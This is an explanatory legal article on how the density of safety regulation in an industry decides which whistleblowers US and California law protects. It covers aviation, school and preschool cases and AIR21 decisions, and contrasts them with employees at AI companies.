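# How the Amount of Safety Regulation in an Industry Determines Which Whistleblowers Are Protected

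## Why a whistleblower's protection can depend on whether a rule exists

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger in an organization to somebody able to act on it. Employees often learn of a hazard before regulators do, and an employer who is free to fire them for mentioning it can keep it hidden. Whistleblower laws therefore forbid employers to punish people for certain reports, but they differ on which reports they cover. Many protect an employee only if the report concerns a breach of law. If two engineers warn of equally lethal defects, such a law can protect only the one whose warning concerns a defect that regulators have written rules about.

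The United States has no general federal statute for whistleblowers in private companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the existing law as a patchwork of federal statutes for particular industries such as railroads and food, state statutes, and judge-made doctrines. For people at the leading AI companies, the institute ranks one state statute, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, above the rest because most of those companies are headquartered in California.

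### At-will employment and the retaliation claim

Most American employees work at will. Under section 2922 of the California Labor Code, either side can end a job of no fixed length at any time by giving notice to the other. The employer may act, in the California Supreme Court's words, "for no reason, or for an arbitrary or irrational reason", as Glick notes in *Wrongful termination in violation of public policy* (2015). But the employer may not dismiss somebody for a reason that the law forbids. Statutes forbid some reasons, such as race or age. Judges have added others by letting employees sue over a dismissal that violates a clearly established public policy. Lawyers in California call this a Tameny claim, after a 1980 case. The policy must appear in a constitution, a statute or a regulation.

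Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation, which is punishment for making a report. A retaliation claim has four parts. The employee must have made a protected disclosure, which is a report that meets the law's conditions on its content, its recipient and the employee's belief in it. The employer must have known of or suspected the report. The employer must have taken an adverse action, such as dismissal or demotion. Finally, the employer must have taken that action at least partly because of the report.

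Justice Kruger's opinion in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022) gives an example. Wallen Lawson managed a sales territory for PPG, a paint manufacturer. He said his supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had asked for, so that the retailer would have to sell it off cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson filed two anonymous complaints with the company's ethics hotline. If he had done only that, PPG might have been able to deny knowing who had complained, but he also told his supervisor directly that he would not take part. PPG fired him some months later.

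PPG said it acted against Lawson because he had often missed his sales targets. The federal trial court required him to prove that this reason was a pretext, and he lost. The California Supreme Court held that the statute sets a different test. The employee has to show only that the report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the employer's action, even if legitimate factors also contributed. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) further helped employees by creating a presumption in their favor, which the employer can rebut, when an employer acts against them within 90 days of the protected activity.

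California law makes it relatively easy for employees to prove causation, which is usually the hardest element because it depends on another person's motives. But this doesn't help an employee whose report was not a protected disclosure.

### What section 1102.5(b) covers

Subdivision (b) of the statute protects employees who disclose information to a public agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or the public. The employee must also have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals a breach of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation.

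Danger does not appear in the subdivision. A hazard can kill people and still fall outside it, if creating the hazard broke no law.

California's legislators and judges have expanded who can receive a protected report and eased the burden of proof, but they have kept the condition that the report point to a breach of law. Justice Liu traces the statute's history in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023). The original 1984 version covered only reports to public agencies. Amendments in 2003 added protection for employees who refuse to take part in unlawful activity, and a 2013 amendment added reports made inside the company. In *Kolla's*, a bartender lost her job after complaining to a nightclub's owner about unpaid wages, and the court held that a report counts even if the recipient already knew of the violation. The California Legislature's 2026 listing of *California Labor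 Code § 1102.5* shows a 2023 amendment as the latest.

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2023), the state's standard jury instruction for these cases, lets a judge tell jurors that the statute does not protect the disclosure of policies an employee considers "merely unwise, wasteful, gross misconduct, or the like", and that the employee's motive is irrelevant because only the content of the disclosure matters. An employee who reports a lawful danger out of concern for the public therefore does not meet the content condition, though a spiteful report of a real violation would.

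Section 1102.5(b) does not contain the words "unsafe working conditions or work practices", but they are the third item on the list of what a whistleblower may disclose in *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, the California Labor Commissioner's Office's model notice for employers to post at work. The notice can therefore give a different impression of what the section covers. Even so, it limits the item to the safety and health of employees, which would not help someone who warns that a product endangers the public. Workers who complain of unsafe workplaces have other protection in California. Glick cites a 1982 decision, *Hentzel v. Singer Co.*, that allowed such a worker to bring a public-policy claim.

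Section 1102.5(b) provides legality-based protection, which applies only when employees report what they reasonably believe is a breach of law. Danger-based protection applies when employees report a serious enough danger, whether or not anybody broke a law. Illinois has a danger-based statute, which covers an activity that "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" (quoted by Bullock and Arnold (2025) in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*).

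### How coverage follows from the rules

Under a legality-based statute, the content of a safety report qualifies for protection if there is a rule covered by the statute that the employee reasonably believes someone broke (the "anchor rule"). Without an anchor rule, the report does not qualify, however serious the danger.

One rule is enough to protect a report, and the employee does not have to identify it. The notes to the Judicial Council's instruction cite *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), in which the court held that an employee need not expressly state which law they think the employer is violating. Reports of lawbreaking by contractors and fellow employees also count. The rule does not have to be a safety rule. For example, an engineer who fears an explosion may find that no regulation covers the faulty valve but that a statute forbids the forged certificate that came with it.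 A report of the forgery would then be protected, while a report about the valve alone would not.

How many safety concerns a whistleblower can tie to a rule that the statute counts depends on regulatory density and the statute's reach. Regulatory density is the share of an industry's realistic safety failures that binding rules already forbid. Reach is which of those rules the statute counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has 100 realistic ways to fail dangerously and binding rules forbid 90 of them. A statute that counts every rule covers all 90. A statute that counts only one agency's rules, which forbid 60 of the failures, covers 60. In an industry whose rules forbid only 10 of 100 failures, even a statute that counts every rule covers only 10. Leaving aside mistaken reports, the share of failures a statute covers can't exceed the industry's regulatory density.

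Density in this sense is not the same as the volume of regulation. A thousand pages of rules on one component do not cover any other component, while one broadly worded duty can forbid failures that nobody had listed in advance. Nobody can measure density exactly, because nobody has a complete list of the ways an industry might fail, and the written list is shortest where the technology is newest. The simple share also gives a minor failure the same weight as a disaster. It is useful for comparing industries whose densities differ widely, but it cannot reliably rank industries whose densities are close.

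Section 1102.5(b) is about as broad as a legality-based statute gets in the United States, since it covers violations of federal, state and local rules on any subject. Some federal statutes cover fewer rules. For example, the Institute for Law & AI describes the Federal Railroad Safety Act as protecting railroad employees who report violations of federal law relating to railroad safety. Reporting a violation of an unrelated state law would not be protected under that act.

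Internal safety policies, industry standards and public promises can look like rules from inside a company, but even section 1102.5(b) leaves them out, because they are not statutes or regulations and breaking one is not by itself a breach of law. A draft report by a California working group on AI appeared to tie protection for lawful but risky conduct to breaches of company policy. Bullock and Arnold objected that if employees are protected only where the company has written a policy, the company has a reason to write weak policies or none. That objection seems right where policies are voluntary, but it is much weaker where a regulator requires companies to write them.

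### One skipped test at three employers

A hypothetical inspector in California discovers that her colleagues have signed off on a product without running a safety test. She tells her manager, and three weeks later the company fires her. The example has three versions, each with a different employer but the same job, evidence and manager.

Suppose she works at an aircraft-parts maker and a federal aviation regulation requires the test before the part ships. That regulation is her anchor rule. She reported to a person with authority over her, the manager plainly knew of the report, and dismissal is an adverse action. Because the company acted within 90 days, the court presumes in her favor. She should win unless the company can show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. The California Supreme Court faced a similar situation in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.*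 (1998), where it had to decide how far aviation regulations protected an aircraft-parts inspector.

Suppose the whistleblower works at a nuclear plant, where no regulation mentions this particular test but the plant's written procedure requires it. A federal regulation obliges the operator to follow its written procedures, so skipping the test violates that regulation. She again has an anchor rule, though an indirect one, and the rest of her claim is unchanged.

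The AI company also has a written procedure that calls for the test, and it may even have published that procedure. But no statute or regulation requires the test or obliges the company to follow its procedure. Her claim under section 1102.5(b) fails because of what she reported, before a court considers the dismissal. The 90-day presumption does not help her, because it runs from a protected activity, and her report was not one. The company could admit that it fired her for the report and still win under this subdivision.

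She might be protected under another law. If the company told investors that it had run the test, she could rely on a law against misleading investors, but she would have to report the false statement and not just the missing test. SB 53, a California law on AI safety, has since given some employees of AI companies separate protection.

Before SB 53 passed, the Institute for Law & AI gave a starker example. Internal testing shows that a model, after minor jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to somebody trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government. Section 1102.5 does not protect that employee unless the release violated some law or regulation. Ganz and Koch make the general point in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026), a guide for legislators,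 that nobody can report a violation if no law prohibits the conduct.

The aircraft-parts inspector can be in the same position. Suppose her colleagues did run the required test and the part passed, but she has come to think the test is too weak to catch a new kind of crack. Nobody has broken a rule, so she cannot tie her warning to a violation. This situation is rarer for her than for the AI inspector because her industry is densely regulated.

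### What reasonable belief changes

The inspector does not have to be right about the facts or the law to be protected. The usual test for her state of mind is reasonable belief, which means that she must sincerely hold the belief and that a person with the same knowledge and training could hold it too. If another shift had run the test and misfiled the result, her report could still qualify.

Cases in which a whistleblower is mistaken about the law are harder. A California appeals court considered one in December 2025, *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*. According to the law firm Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*, Manuel Contreras drove forklifts for a produce company and found that colleagues with similar duties earned more. A deputy labor commissioner told him that the company might be violating the state's Equal Pay Act. He printed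 the agency's seven-page FAQ about the act, showed it to coworkers and asked for a raise. The company sent him home and fired him the next day.

The act forbids unequal pay on grounds of sex, race or ethnicity, and Contreras testified that he did not think any of these explained his wages. A jury nonetheless found for him on all his claims and awarded $172,428. The trial judge threw out the whistleblower verdict, reasoning that Contreras had relied on a law that did not exist. The appeals court restored it. The court agreed that an employee "may not rely on a perceived violation of a nonexistent law", in a passage that Yeyni and Thorpe quote in *Wage Complaints in California* (2026). But it found that Contreras had "some legal foundation for his suspicion" because the equal pay statute was real, even though he had misread it.

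Misreading a law can be hard to distinguish from believing in one that doesn't exist. The trial judge described Contreras as believing in a law that guarantees everyone equal pay for equal work, which California does not have. But Contreras could point to an actual statute on the subject, an ambiguous official document and an official's mistaken advice, and these seem to have persuaded the appeals court. The law firm Ogletree Deakins stresses another part of the ruling, that a jury decides whether a belief was reasonable. This tends to help employees at trial, but it also means that employees deciding whether to speak up cannot be sure whether a jury will find their belief reasonable. The court also emphasized Contreras's lack of legal training, so a compliance officer who made the same mistake might fare worse.

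The ruling helps the AI inspector only if there is a law for her to misread. If she feels sure that some law must forbid releasing an untested model, but no law deals with the subject, her belief is close to the kind the court ruled out, which rests on a nonexistent law. Suppose the state then passes a statute requiring tests for certain large models, and she wrongly but reasonably thinks her company's model is one of them. Her belief now has the kind of foundation that Contreras had. A new rule can therefore protect somewhat more reports than there are breaches of it, because it also protects people who make reasonable mistakes about what it covers. In a heavily regulated industry, where most concerns are closely related to some rule, this extra protection is considerable.

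Employees who refuse to take part in an activity, unlike those who report it, are not protected by a reasonable but mistaken belief that it is illegal. Subdivision (c) of section 1102.5 protects a refusal only if the activity would in fact break a statute, rule or regulation, and the Judicial Council's directions leave that question to the judge. An inspector who reasonably misreads the law can win a claim over reporting a skipped test, but she has no claim over refusing to sign the release papers.

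## How a California court used aviation regulations to protect an aircraft-parts inspector

Richard Green inspected parts for Ralee Engineering, which made fuselage and wing components for aircraft makers such as Boeing and Northrop. Ralee had hired him in 1968 as an at-will employee, and by the early 1990s he worked nights on a team of four that checked parts before they left the factory. His allegations appear in Justice Chin's majority opinion for the California Supreme Court in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998). Green said that from 1990 Ralee shipped parts that had failed his team's inspections. He objected to supervisors, managers and the company's president, but told nobody outside the company while he worked there.

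An earlier ruling in the same case, the California Court of Appeal's *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1997), adds that Green also objected to inspectors filling in Northrop's reports in pencil, which Northrop's contract did not allow. Ralee switched to pens for Northrop but kept sending failed parts to Boeing, and Green began photocopying the inspection reports. In March 1991 Ralee closed the night shift, citing a fall in orders, and dismissed him. It kept other inspectors from the same shift, some with only three or four years at the company. Green later showed his photocopies to Boeing, which visited Ralee unannounced, found that someone had altered records to conceal defects, and canceled its contract.

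Neither court decided whether Ralee shipped bad parts or fired Green for objecting. They decided only whether an inspector fired for such complaints could sue. Ralee had asked for summary judgment, which ends a case before trial if one side would lose even on its own version of the facts, so the judges had to assume that Green's version was right. The Court of Appeal warned that the evidence at trial might reveal "a very different story" and clear the company completely.

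Green had to rely on a public-policy claim because section 1102.5(b) then protected only reports to public agencies, and Congress had not yet passed the federal whistleblower statute for aviation. Ralee argued that it could lawfully have fired Green for his complaints because no statute or constitutional provision embodied the policy he relied on. The trial judge agreed, and remarked that Green was an at-will employee who continually griped about how the company did business.

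### The four conditions for a public-policy claim

In the earliest California cases of this kind, employers had ordered employees to commit crimes. The employee in *Petermann* (1959) had refused to lie under oath to a legislative committee, and the employee in *Tameny* (1980) had refused to join an illegal price-fixing scheme. It was obvious, even without a theory of public policy, that employers should not be able to fire people for such refusals. Later cases were less clear. In *Foley* (1988), an employee told management about his supervisor's history of embezzlement, and the California Supreme Court rejected his claim because the information served the employer's private interest rather than the public's.

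By 1997 the court had set four conditions for the public policy behind a wrongful-discharge claim, which the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2430. Wrongful Discharge in Violation of Public Policy* (2025) still lists in its notes. The policy must be supported by a constitutional or statutory provision, benefit the public and not just an individual, have existed when the employer dismissed the employee, and be "fundamental" and "substantial". A judge decides whether dismissing someone for the alleged reason would violate such a policy, and the jury decides whether that was the employer's real reason.

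Air safety benefits the public, and Chin readily found it fundamental. The first condition was harder for Green to meet. It came from Justice Arabian's opinion in *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance* (1992). Vincent Gantt was a sales manager who lost his job after supporting a colleague's sexual harassment complaint. He won because a California statute made it a crime to interfere with the state's investigation of her complaint. But the court went further than his case required and announced that every public-policy claim must be "tethered to" policies found in constitutions or statutes.

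Arabian justified the limit by arguing that judges who look for public policy outside constitutions and statutes may mistake their own preferences for it, and that employers need fair notice of what they may not do, which those sources provide. Courts in some other states were less strict. New Jersey's accepted regulations and judicial decisions as sources of policy, and in some instances professional codes of ethics. Justice Kennard objected in *Gantt* that employers and their lawyers can look up a judicial decision as readily as a statute. She also pointed out that the court did not need to rule on the question, because nobody in the case had relied on a policy from outside the statutes.

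### Why a regulation counted

Green's case did raise the question, because the rules closest to his complaint were regulations. The Federal Aviation Act required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote safe flight by setting minimum standards for the design, materials, construction and quality of aircraft, and the FAA wrote the detailed rules. Chin reasoned that a regulation is valid only if it stays within the authority the statute gives the agency and serves the statute's purpose. A public policy found in a valid regulation is therefore tethered to a statute. Legislators chose the policy and an agency carried it out, so a judge who relies on it is not inventing policy. The court overruled *Gantt* to the extent that the decision conflicted with this reasoning, but it accepted only regulations that serve a substantial public policy.

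Chin also drew on section 1102.5(b), which listed regulations alongside statutes. He took this as evidence that legislators wanted employees to challenge violations of both.

The most important rule, section 21.143 of the FAA's regulations, required a "prime manufacturer" (a company such as Boeing that builds the finished aircraft) to submit its inspection and test procedures to the FAA for approval. The procedures had to ensure that every article matched the approved design and was safe to operate. They also had to cover parts from suppliers, including those the manufacturer could not fully inspect on delivery.

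Green at first cited the whole Federal Aviation Act and the Code of Federal Regulations, and the Court of Appeal found the relevant sections through its own research. The Supreme Court accepted this, but added that a public-policy claim will fail at summary judgment if the employee has still not identified its legal basis. In a densely regulated industry, an employee's claim can survive even if it is vague at first, because a suitable rule probably exists for someone to find.

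Chin also relied on the regulation to reject Ralee's argument that Green had complained only about the company's internal practices. The court had held in *Turner* (1994) that breaches of an employer's own policies do not support a public-policy claim. Chin distinguished that case because federal law required the quality-control system that included Ralee's inspections.

### How Boeing's duty reached Ralee

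Section 21.143 was addressed to manufacturers like Boeing, and Ralee had apparently never applied for FAA certification. Chin connected the rule to Ralee through Boeing, which had to assure the FAA that its aircraft were sound and relied on its suppliers' inspections to do so. If Ralee passed off failed parts as good ones, Boeing would unknowingly give the FAA false information. Ralee could therefore defeat the rule's purpose, even though it had no direct duty under the rule. Chin cited a 1956 federal case about a subcontractor that delivered aircraft cockpits with false approval certificates. The subcontractor had violated a federal fraud statute even though nobody proved that the cockpits were defective.

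The court conceded that Ralee, as a supplier, might not have broken the FAA's regulations. It held that Green could sue anyway, because Ralee's alleged conduct violated the policy behind the regulations and an employee with "reasonably based suspicions" of a violation does not have to prove one. A public-policy claim can therefore cover somewhat more conduct than the rule that supports it. How much more is uncertain, because the Judicial Council's notes also quote a 2012 appeals decision, *Dutra*, which held that limits written into a statute also limit the public-policy claim.

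The FAA has since addressed suppliers explicitly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 21.137 Quality system* (2013) required manufacturers to have procedures requiring each supplier to report nonconforming parts to them. But the duty to have these procedures fell on the manufacturer, and it still does in the current version, the FAA's *§ 21.137 Quality system*. A supplier could therefore still argue, as Ralee did, that the rule binds only its customer.

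### Whether Ralee had fair notice

Five of the seven justices ruled for Green. Four agreed on Chin's reasoning. Kennard would also have allowed claims based on any fundamental policy in existing law, including judicial decisions. Justices Baxter and Brown dissented.

Baxter's main objection was that the regulation did not apply to Ralee, though he did not dispute the importance of air safety. In *Jennings* (1994), the court had refused to hold a small employer liable under the policy behind an age-discrimination law that exempted small employers, because an exempt company could not be expected to know that the law might still make it liable. He complained that a supplier now had to know its customers' regulations as well as its own. The FAA had chosen to supervise manufacturers, and nothing in the record showed that it had ever investigated Ralee. The only known result of Green's disclosures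 was that Boeing stopped buying from the company, which looked to Baxter like the end of a private business relationship.

Baxter also thought the majority had overridden the legislature's choice to protect only employees who went to a public agency. Brown agreed with him and added that the majority's test was circular, since judges had to look for important policies with no guidance on how to recognize one. She allowed that regulations might support some claims, but not this one.

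The majority concluded that Ralee had notice because "no reasonable parts manufacturer" could read the FAA's rules and think itself free to supply defective parts to aircraft companies. Green had also told Ralee he believed it was shipping defective parts for passenger aircraft, so the company knew what his complaint was about.

This answer is convincing about Ralee but less so as a general rule. A company that makes wing components knows not to ship the ones that fail inspection, whether or not it has read section 21.143. But it knows this because defective parts are dangerous, and Baxter was right that the majority never explained why a supplier would have consulted a rule about manufacturers' certificates. If obvious danger gave employers enough notice, courts would not need the regulation, but Chin's argument depended on having one. Baxter read the majority as accepting that Congress's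 general policy of promoting air safety was too broad to support a lawsuit by itself.

### A hospitalized student and a full classroom

If protection depends on having a rule, a safety complaint that no rule supports should fail even when a jury believes the employee. This happened to James Carter, a teacher and basketball coach at a California high school. Justice Irion's opinion in *Carter v. Escondido Union High School District* (2007) gives the facts in the light most favorable to Carter, because the jury had found in his favor. The school's football coach told a senior that he was too small for top-level college football and suggested protein drinks containing creatine, a legal supplement. The student bought one, and about a week after drinking it he had kidney problems and went to the hospital. Carter told the athletic director what the coach had recommended, and the director said he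 would do nothing unless the parents got involved.

Carter moved to a school in another district, where the football coach's wife became interim principal. After two years the district declined to renew his probationary post. The jury found that his report about the coach was a motivating reason for that decision and set his damages at $1,185,258.

The appeals court reversed the judgment because no law forbade what the coach had done. Carter relied on a statute that lets school staff help pupils take prescribed medication if a doctor and a parent have agreed in writing. The statute's regulations counted nutritional supplements as medication, but the statute itself only permitted certain help and did not clearly prohibit anything. Nobody had prescribed the shake, and no staff member had helped the student take it. Irion added that if the statute covered the coach's advice, it would also forbid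 a teacher to suggest vitamins or hand lotion. She wrote that the district's decision might have been "arbitrary, misguided and petty" but was not illegal.

Section 1102.5 did not protect Carter either. He had not disclosed a violation, and he went to the athletic director because a student was hurt, not because he thought the coach had broken a law. Even if he had thought so, the court saw no reasonable basis for the belief, since creatine was legal.

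The teacher might have had a better case if the coach had recommended a different supplement. Section 49030 of the California Education Code bars pupils in interscholastic high-school sports from using supplements that contain synephrine or substances prohibited by the US Anti-Doping Agency. A teacher who reported a coach for recommending one of those could at least cite that prohibition.

Carter's case is an imperfect comparison with Green's because the danger was more open to doubt. Defective aircraft parts can kill many people, while neither side in *Carter* offered any evidence at trial about creatine. But the court did not base its decision on doubt about the danger. It acknowledged that there might be sound reasons to stop coaches from recommending such products, but said that legislators would have to pass the law.

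A closer match is *Scott v. Phoenix Schools, Inc.* (2009). Jennifer Scott, the director of a preschool, told a mother that there was no room for her two-year-old. Two teachers had left that summer, and state regulations required one teacher for every 12 children, or a fully qualified teacher and an aide for up to 18. The company fired Scott for failing to enroll the child. A jury awarded her $1,108,247 in compensation and another $750,000 in punitive damages. The appeals court upheld the compensation but struck out the punitive damages. In his opinion, Justice Blease cited *Green* for the principle that a regulation can supply the public policy needed for a wrongful-firing claim.

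Scott's claim was based on a refusal and Carter's on a report, but both had to meet the same conditions. No child had been harmed at Scott's preschool, and the court admitted it was hard to tell whether one more child would have broken the staffing ratio, whereas Carter's report followed a student's hospitalization. Scott still kept her award of about $1.1 million and Carter lost a slightly larger one, largely because regulators had set a ratio for classroom staffing but had made no rule about creatine.

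### An engineer in a gap between aviation rules

Aviation has similar gaps. Brian Terry, an aerospace engineer, worked for D3 Technologies on the tail section of a Mitsubishi passenger jet. His managers wanted him to sign a report certifying that tail components could withstand vibration in flight. Terry refused because he did not have the vibration data. The report was late, Mitsubishi withheld a $5 million payment, and D3 fired him.

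Terry relied on *Green* but lost at summary judgment. In *Terry v. D3 Technologies* (2014), an unpublished decision that other courts generally may not cite as precedent, the California Court of Appeal accepted his evidence as true for the purpose of the appeal and agreed that the FAA's safety rules express a fundamental public policy. But Terry's report belonged to the preliminary design stage, which the FAA does not regulate. It was an early draft that D3 later revised at least eight times, whereas Green's inspections had contributed to what Boeing told the FAA.

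The court's distinction is somewhat persuasive, because later testing might well have caught an error in the draft. Terry argued that a false figure in an early report could survive into the documents submitted for certification. The judges replied that the FAA might have good reasons to leave early design work unregulated, such as letting engineers exchange ideas freely, and that a court should not extend the rules to cover it. Terry therefore had no regulation on which to base his claim, although he worked in one of the most heavily regulated industries in the country. A whistleblower's protection depends on how many rules cover the particular failure at the stage of work where it occurs.

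## How the federal aviation whistleblower law turns safety rules into protection

Less than two years after Richard Green won the right to sue Ralee, Congress passed a whistleblower statute for aviation. The statute, which lawyers call AIR21, is section 519 of the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century, enacted on April 5, 2000. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, investigates complaints under it. The original statute barred air carriers and their contractors and subcontractors from retaliating against employees who reported safety violations (OSHA, 2003).

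Green had to persuade judges that the FAA's regulations expressed a fundamental public policy and that the policy extended to his employer. An employee with an AIR21 complaint does not have to make that argument, because Congress has already decided that reports about these rules deserve protection. But the employee must still connect the report to a rule, because AIR21 is a legality-based statute. It protects so many safety reports mainly because aviation has so many safety rules.

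### What the statute counts

The current U.S. Code protects employees who tell their employer or the federal government about an actual or alleged violation of any FAA "order, regulation, or standard" or of other federal laws on aviation safety.

The FAA's rules cover how manufacturers design and build aircraft, how airlines maintain them, who may fly them and how long crews may work. The statute also protects employees who report violations of FAA orders, which, unlike regulations, can apply to a single company. The information they report only has to relate to an actual or alleged violation. Employees are protected even before they report if the employer knows that they are about to.

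AIR21 covers fewer rules than section 1102.5(b) of the California Labor Code, which covers federal, state, and local rules on any subject. The difference matters little for aviation employees who report safety problems, since the federal government writes nearly all aviation safety rules. AIR21 does not list journalists or state agencies among those who can receive a report. It also excludes employees who deliberately cause a safety violation on their own initiative.

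### A deferred repair, a false record and a tired pilot

Airlines routinely fly aircraft with broken equipment. FAA rules allow this if the broken item is on a minimum equipment list, which sets out what may be out of service and under what conditions. Charter operators must also follow section 135.65 of the FAA's regulations, which requires pilots to log mechanical irregularities and anyone who defers a repair to record the deferral. A mechanic who complains that a repair has waited too long may therefore be reporting a breach of the list or a missing log entry. If the defect is serious, the mechanic can also rely on the general rule against flying an aircraft that is not airworthy.

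A falsified record is a simpler case because FAA regulations forbid fraudulent or intentionally false entries in required maintenance records, whether or not anything is wrong with the aircraft. An employee who cannot show that a part is dangerous can still report that someone signed for an inspection that never happened.

The FAA has written rules even about fatigue, which sounds like a matter of judgment. Since 2014, pilots at passenger airlines have had to get at least ten hours of rest before a duty period and declare themselves fit before each flight. If a pilot reports being too tired, the airline may not let them fly. Cargo airlines follow older limits unless they opt in to these rules. A tired cargo pilot therefore has fewer specific rules to cite than a tired passenger airline pilot, although both can cite the general ban on careless or reckless flying.

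Don Douglas, a pilot with 16 years at SkyWest, told the airline's crew schedulers that he and his crew were physically incapable of another flight after only a few hours of rest. SkyWest argued that this was not protected activity. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals in these cases, rejected that argument, according to The Employment Law Group's *ARB Rules that Pilot Engaged in Protected Conduct When He Declared*.

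### How loosely a report can be tied to a rule

The Administrative Review Board does not expect employees to write their complaints like legal briefs. In *Jones v. Exclusive Jets* (2024), a charter pilot had emailed managers a list of safety complaints and made maintenance log entries, some of which grounded the aircraft. The company fired him and later argued that the log entries from his last set of flights were not protected. The board agreed that a log entry alone is not necessarily a protected report. But Jones had already complained that other pilots were failing to log defects. The board read his entries together with those complaints and concluded that he had "effectively reported" violations of section 135.65(b) by the pilots who flew the aircraft before him.

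An employee's report does not have to mention a violation. Bondurant, who worked for Southwest Airlines, told senior managers that the airline had transported lithium batteries unsafely. The board held that an employee must reasonably believe there was a violation but need not have told management so, according to the National Law Review's *ARB Decision Underscores Broad Scope Whistleblower Protection Airline Employees*. The ruling left the question of protection open for a hearing. The board also reversed a decision against Dawn Sewade, a helicopter pilot for Halo-Flight who had reported what she reasonably believed were unsafe aircraft conditions. The Employment Law Group's *ARB Reverses ALJ and Finds Pilot Engaged In Protected Activity Under* adds that the board let her pursue a claim that a retaliatory warning had forced her out of the job.

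These employees described facts, and the board could look for the rule later, as the Court of Appeal had done for Green.

The connection between a report and a rule can be indirect. Mazenko, a business-jet pilot, repeatedly told his company that it lacked authorizations it needed to fly abroad. One concerned the minimum equipment list. The company had permission to use the general list for its type of aircraft, but Mazenko had found an article explaining that this permission was not valid in Europe. The FAA rule connected to his report was section 91.703(a), which requires operators of American aircraft to obey the flight rules of whatever country they are in, so a breach of European rules could also violate FAA rules.

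The judge who first heard the case thought Mazenko had no reasonable belief in a violation, partly because the company's chief operating officer had told him that the existing authorization was sufficient and that the FAA's inspector agreed. In June 2024 the Administrative Review Board found that Mazenko had sincerely believed in the violation, and told the judge to reconsider whether the belief was reasonable. It did not matter whether he could have prevented a violation or whether his employer had required him to commit one.

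The Administrative Review Board took a narrower view in July 2026, in a railroad worker's case under a different statute. The worker, Ingrodi, had refused to work while seriously ill. He argued that working would have broken federal law because federal regulations require railroads to maintain safety policies, and his employer's policies required workers to be alert. The board thought this would extend the protection too far. It probably treated the cases differently because section 91.703(a) itself requires operators to obey foreign rules, while Ingrodi relied on a regulation that required the railroad to have policies. He was also defending a refusal to work, which the railroad statute treats separately from a report.

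AIR21's text does not mention refusals, but the board has protected some. DeBuse was observing a flight when the only pilot qualified to fly the aircraft left the cockpit at altitude without wearing an oxygen mask. He reported the pilot and later refused to train with him. The company put DeBuse on unpaid leave and eventually dismissed him. The board upheld his award in December 2024 because he reasonably believed that more training flights with this pilot would violate FAA rules, including the ban on reckless operation. California's section 1102.5(c) would have required him to show that the flights would actually have been illegal.

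### Complaints that are not about aviation safety

Not every complaint by an airline employee is an aviation complaint. Hukman, a customer service agent at American Airlines, reported inaccurate passenger manifests and improper weight-and-balance procedures between 2010 and 2012. A judge found that she engaged in protected activity. But she had also accused coworkers of monitoring her apartment, bugging parts of the airport and practicing witchcraft. The airline required a psychiatric examination and put her on unpaid leave until it had the results. It later treated her as having resigned because she did not complete the treatment the psychiatrist recommended.

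In July 2026 the board upheld the examination, the treatment requirement and the end of her employment, because American had proved that it would have taken these steps even without the safety reports. The board stressed that AIR21 is not a general remedy for workplace disputes unrelated to aviation safety. Hukman won only on the roughly two months of unpaid leave before the results arrived.

That same month the board rejected a claim by Hall, an anesthesiologist who said he had suffered retaliation for reporting safety concerns. He worked for a medical practice that served a hospital. The hospital's parent system partly owned an air-ambulance company, but neither the practice nor the hospital performed safety functions such as maintenance or dispatch for the company. The board held that providing medical care is not the same as providing air safety services, so the statute would not have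 covered Hall's employers even if the danger to patients had been real.

A claim can also fail because of location. In the AIR21 case *Shi v. Moog* (2019), a judge had dismissed a complaint because hearing it would have meant applying the statute outside the United States. Aviation supply chains cross borders, so this limit excludes some of the people who make parts for American aircraft.

### From complaint to final order

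An employee has 90 days after the retaliation to complain to the Labor Department, which notifies the employer and the FAA. The FAA can look into the safety problem while OSHA investigates the retaliation. OSHA must drop the complaint unless the employee makes an initial showing that the report contributed to the employer's action. It must also stop investigating if the employer proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Wallen Lawson benefited from essentially the same tests in California.

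An employer needs more than a list of the employee's faults to prove this defense. The company that fired Jones said it did so because his performance problems had become critical, but it had no record of the warnings or retraining one would expect if his work had been getting worse. It had also promoted him to captain five months after his only negative evaluation. Jones received $196,005 in back pay plus interest, and $15,000 for emotional distress.

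OSHA is supposed to reach its findings within 60 days. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, it issues a preliminary order, which can put the employee back in the job immediately. Either side has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing before a Labor Department administrative law judge. The loser can appeal to the Administrative Review Board and then to a federal appeals court. Employees who win can get reinstatement, back pay, compensation and their legal costs. The statute does not provide for punitive damages, and an employee who files a frivolous complaint may have to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees.

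The department is also supposed to issue a final order within 120 days after the hearing ends. Hukman complained in February 2013, had her hearing in April 2021 and got the board's decision in July 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report corporate fraud, lets employees take their case to federal court if the department has not decided it within 180 days. Truck drivers have a similar right after 210 days. AIR21 does not give aviation employees this right. They can ask a court to make the department perform its duties, but they cannot move the dispute to a jury.

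If an employer ignores a final order, the Labor Department or the employee can sue to enforce it. In May 2024, Congress strengthened enforcement by letting the FAA impose a civil penalty as well. An airline that might treat a back-pay award as a minor cost has more reason to worry about its safety regulator.

### The manufacturers that Congress added in 2020

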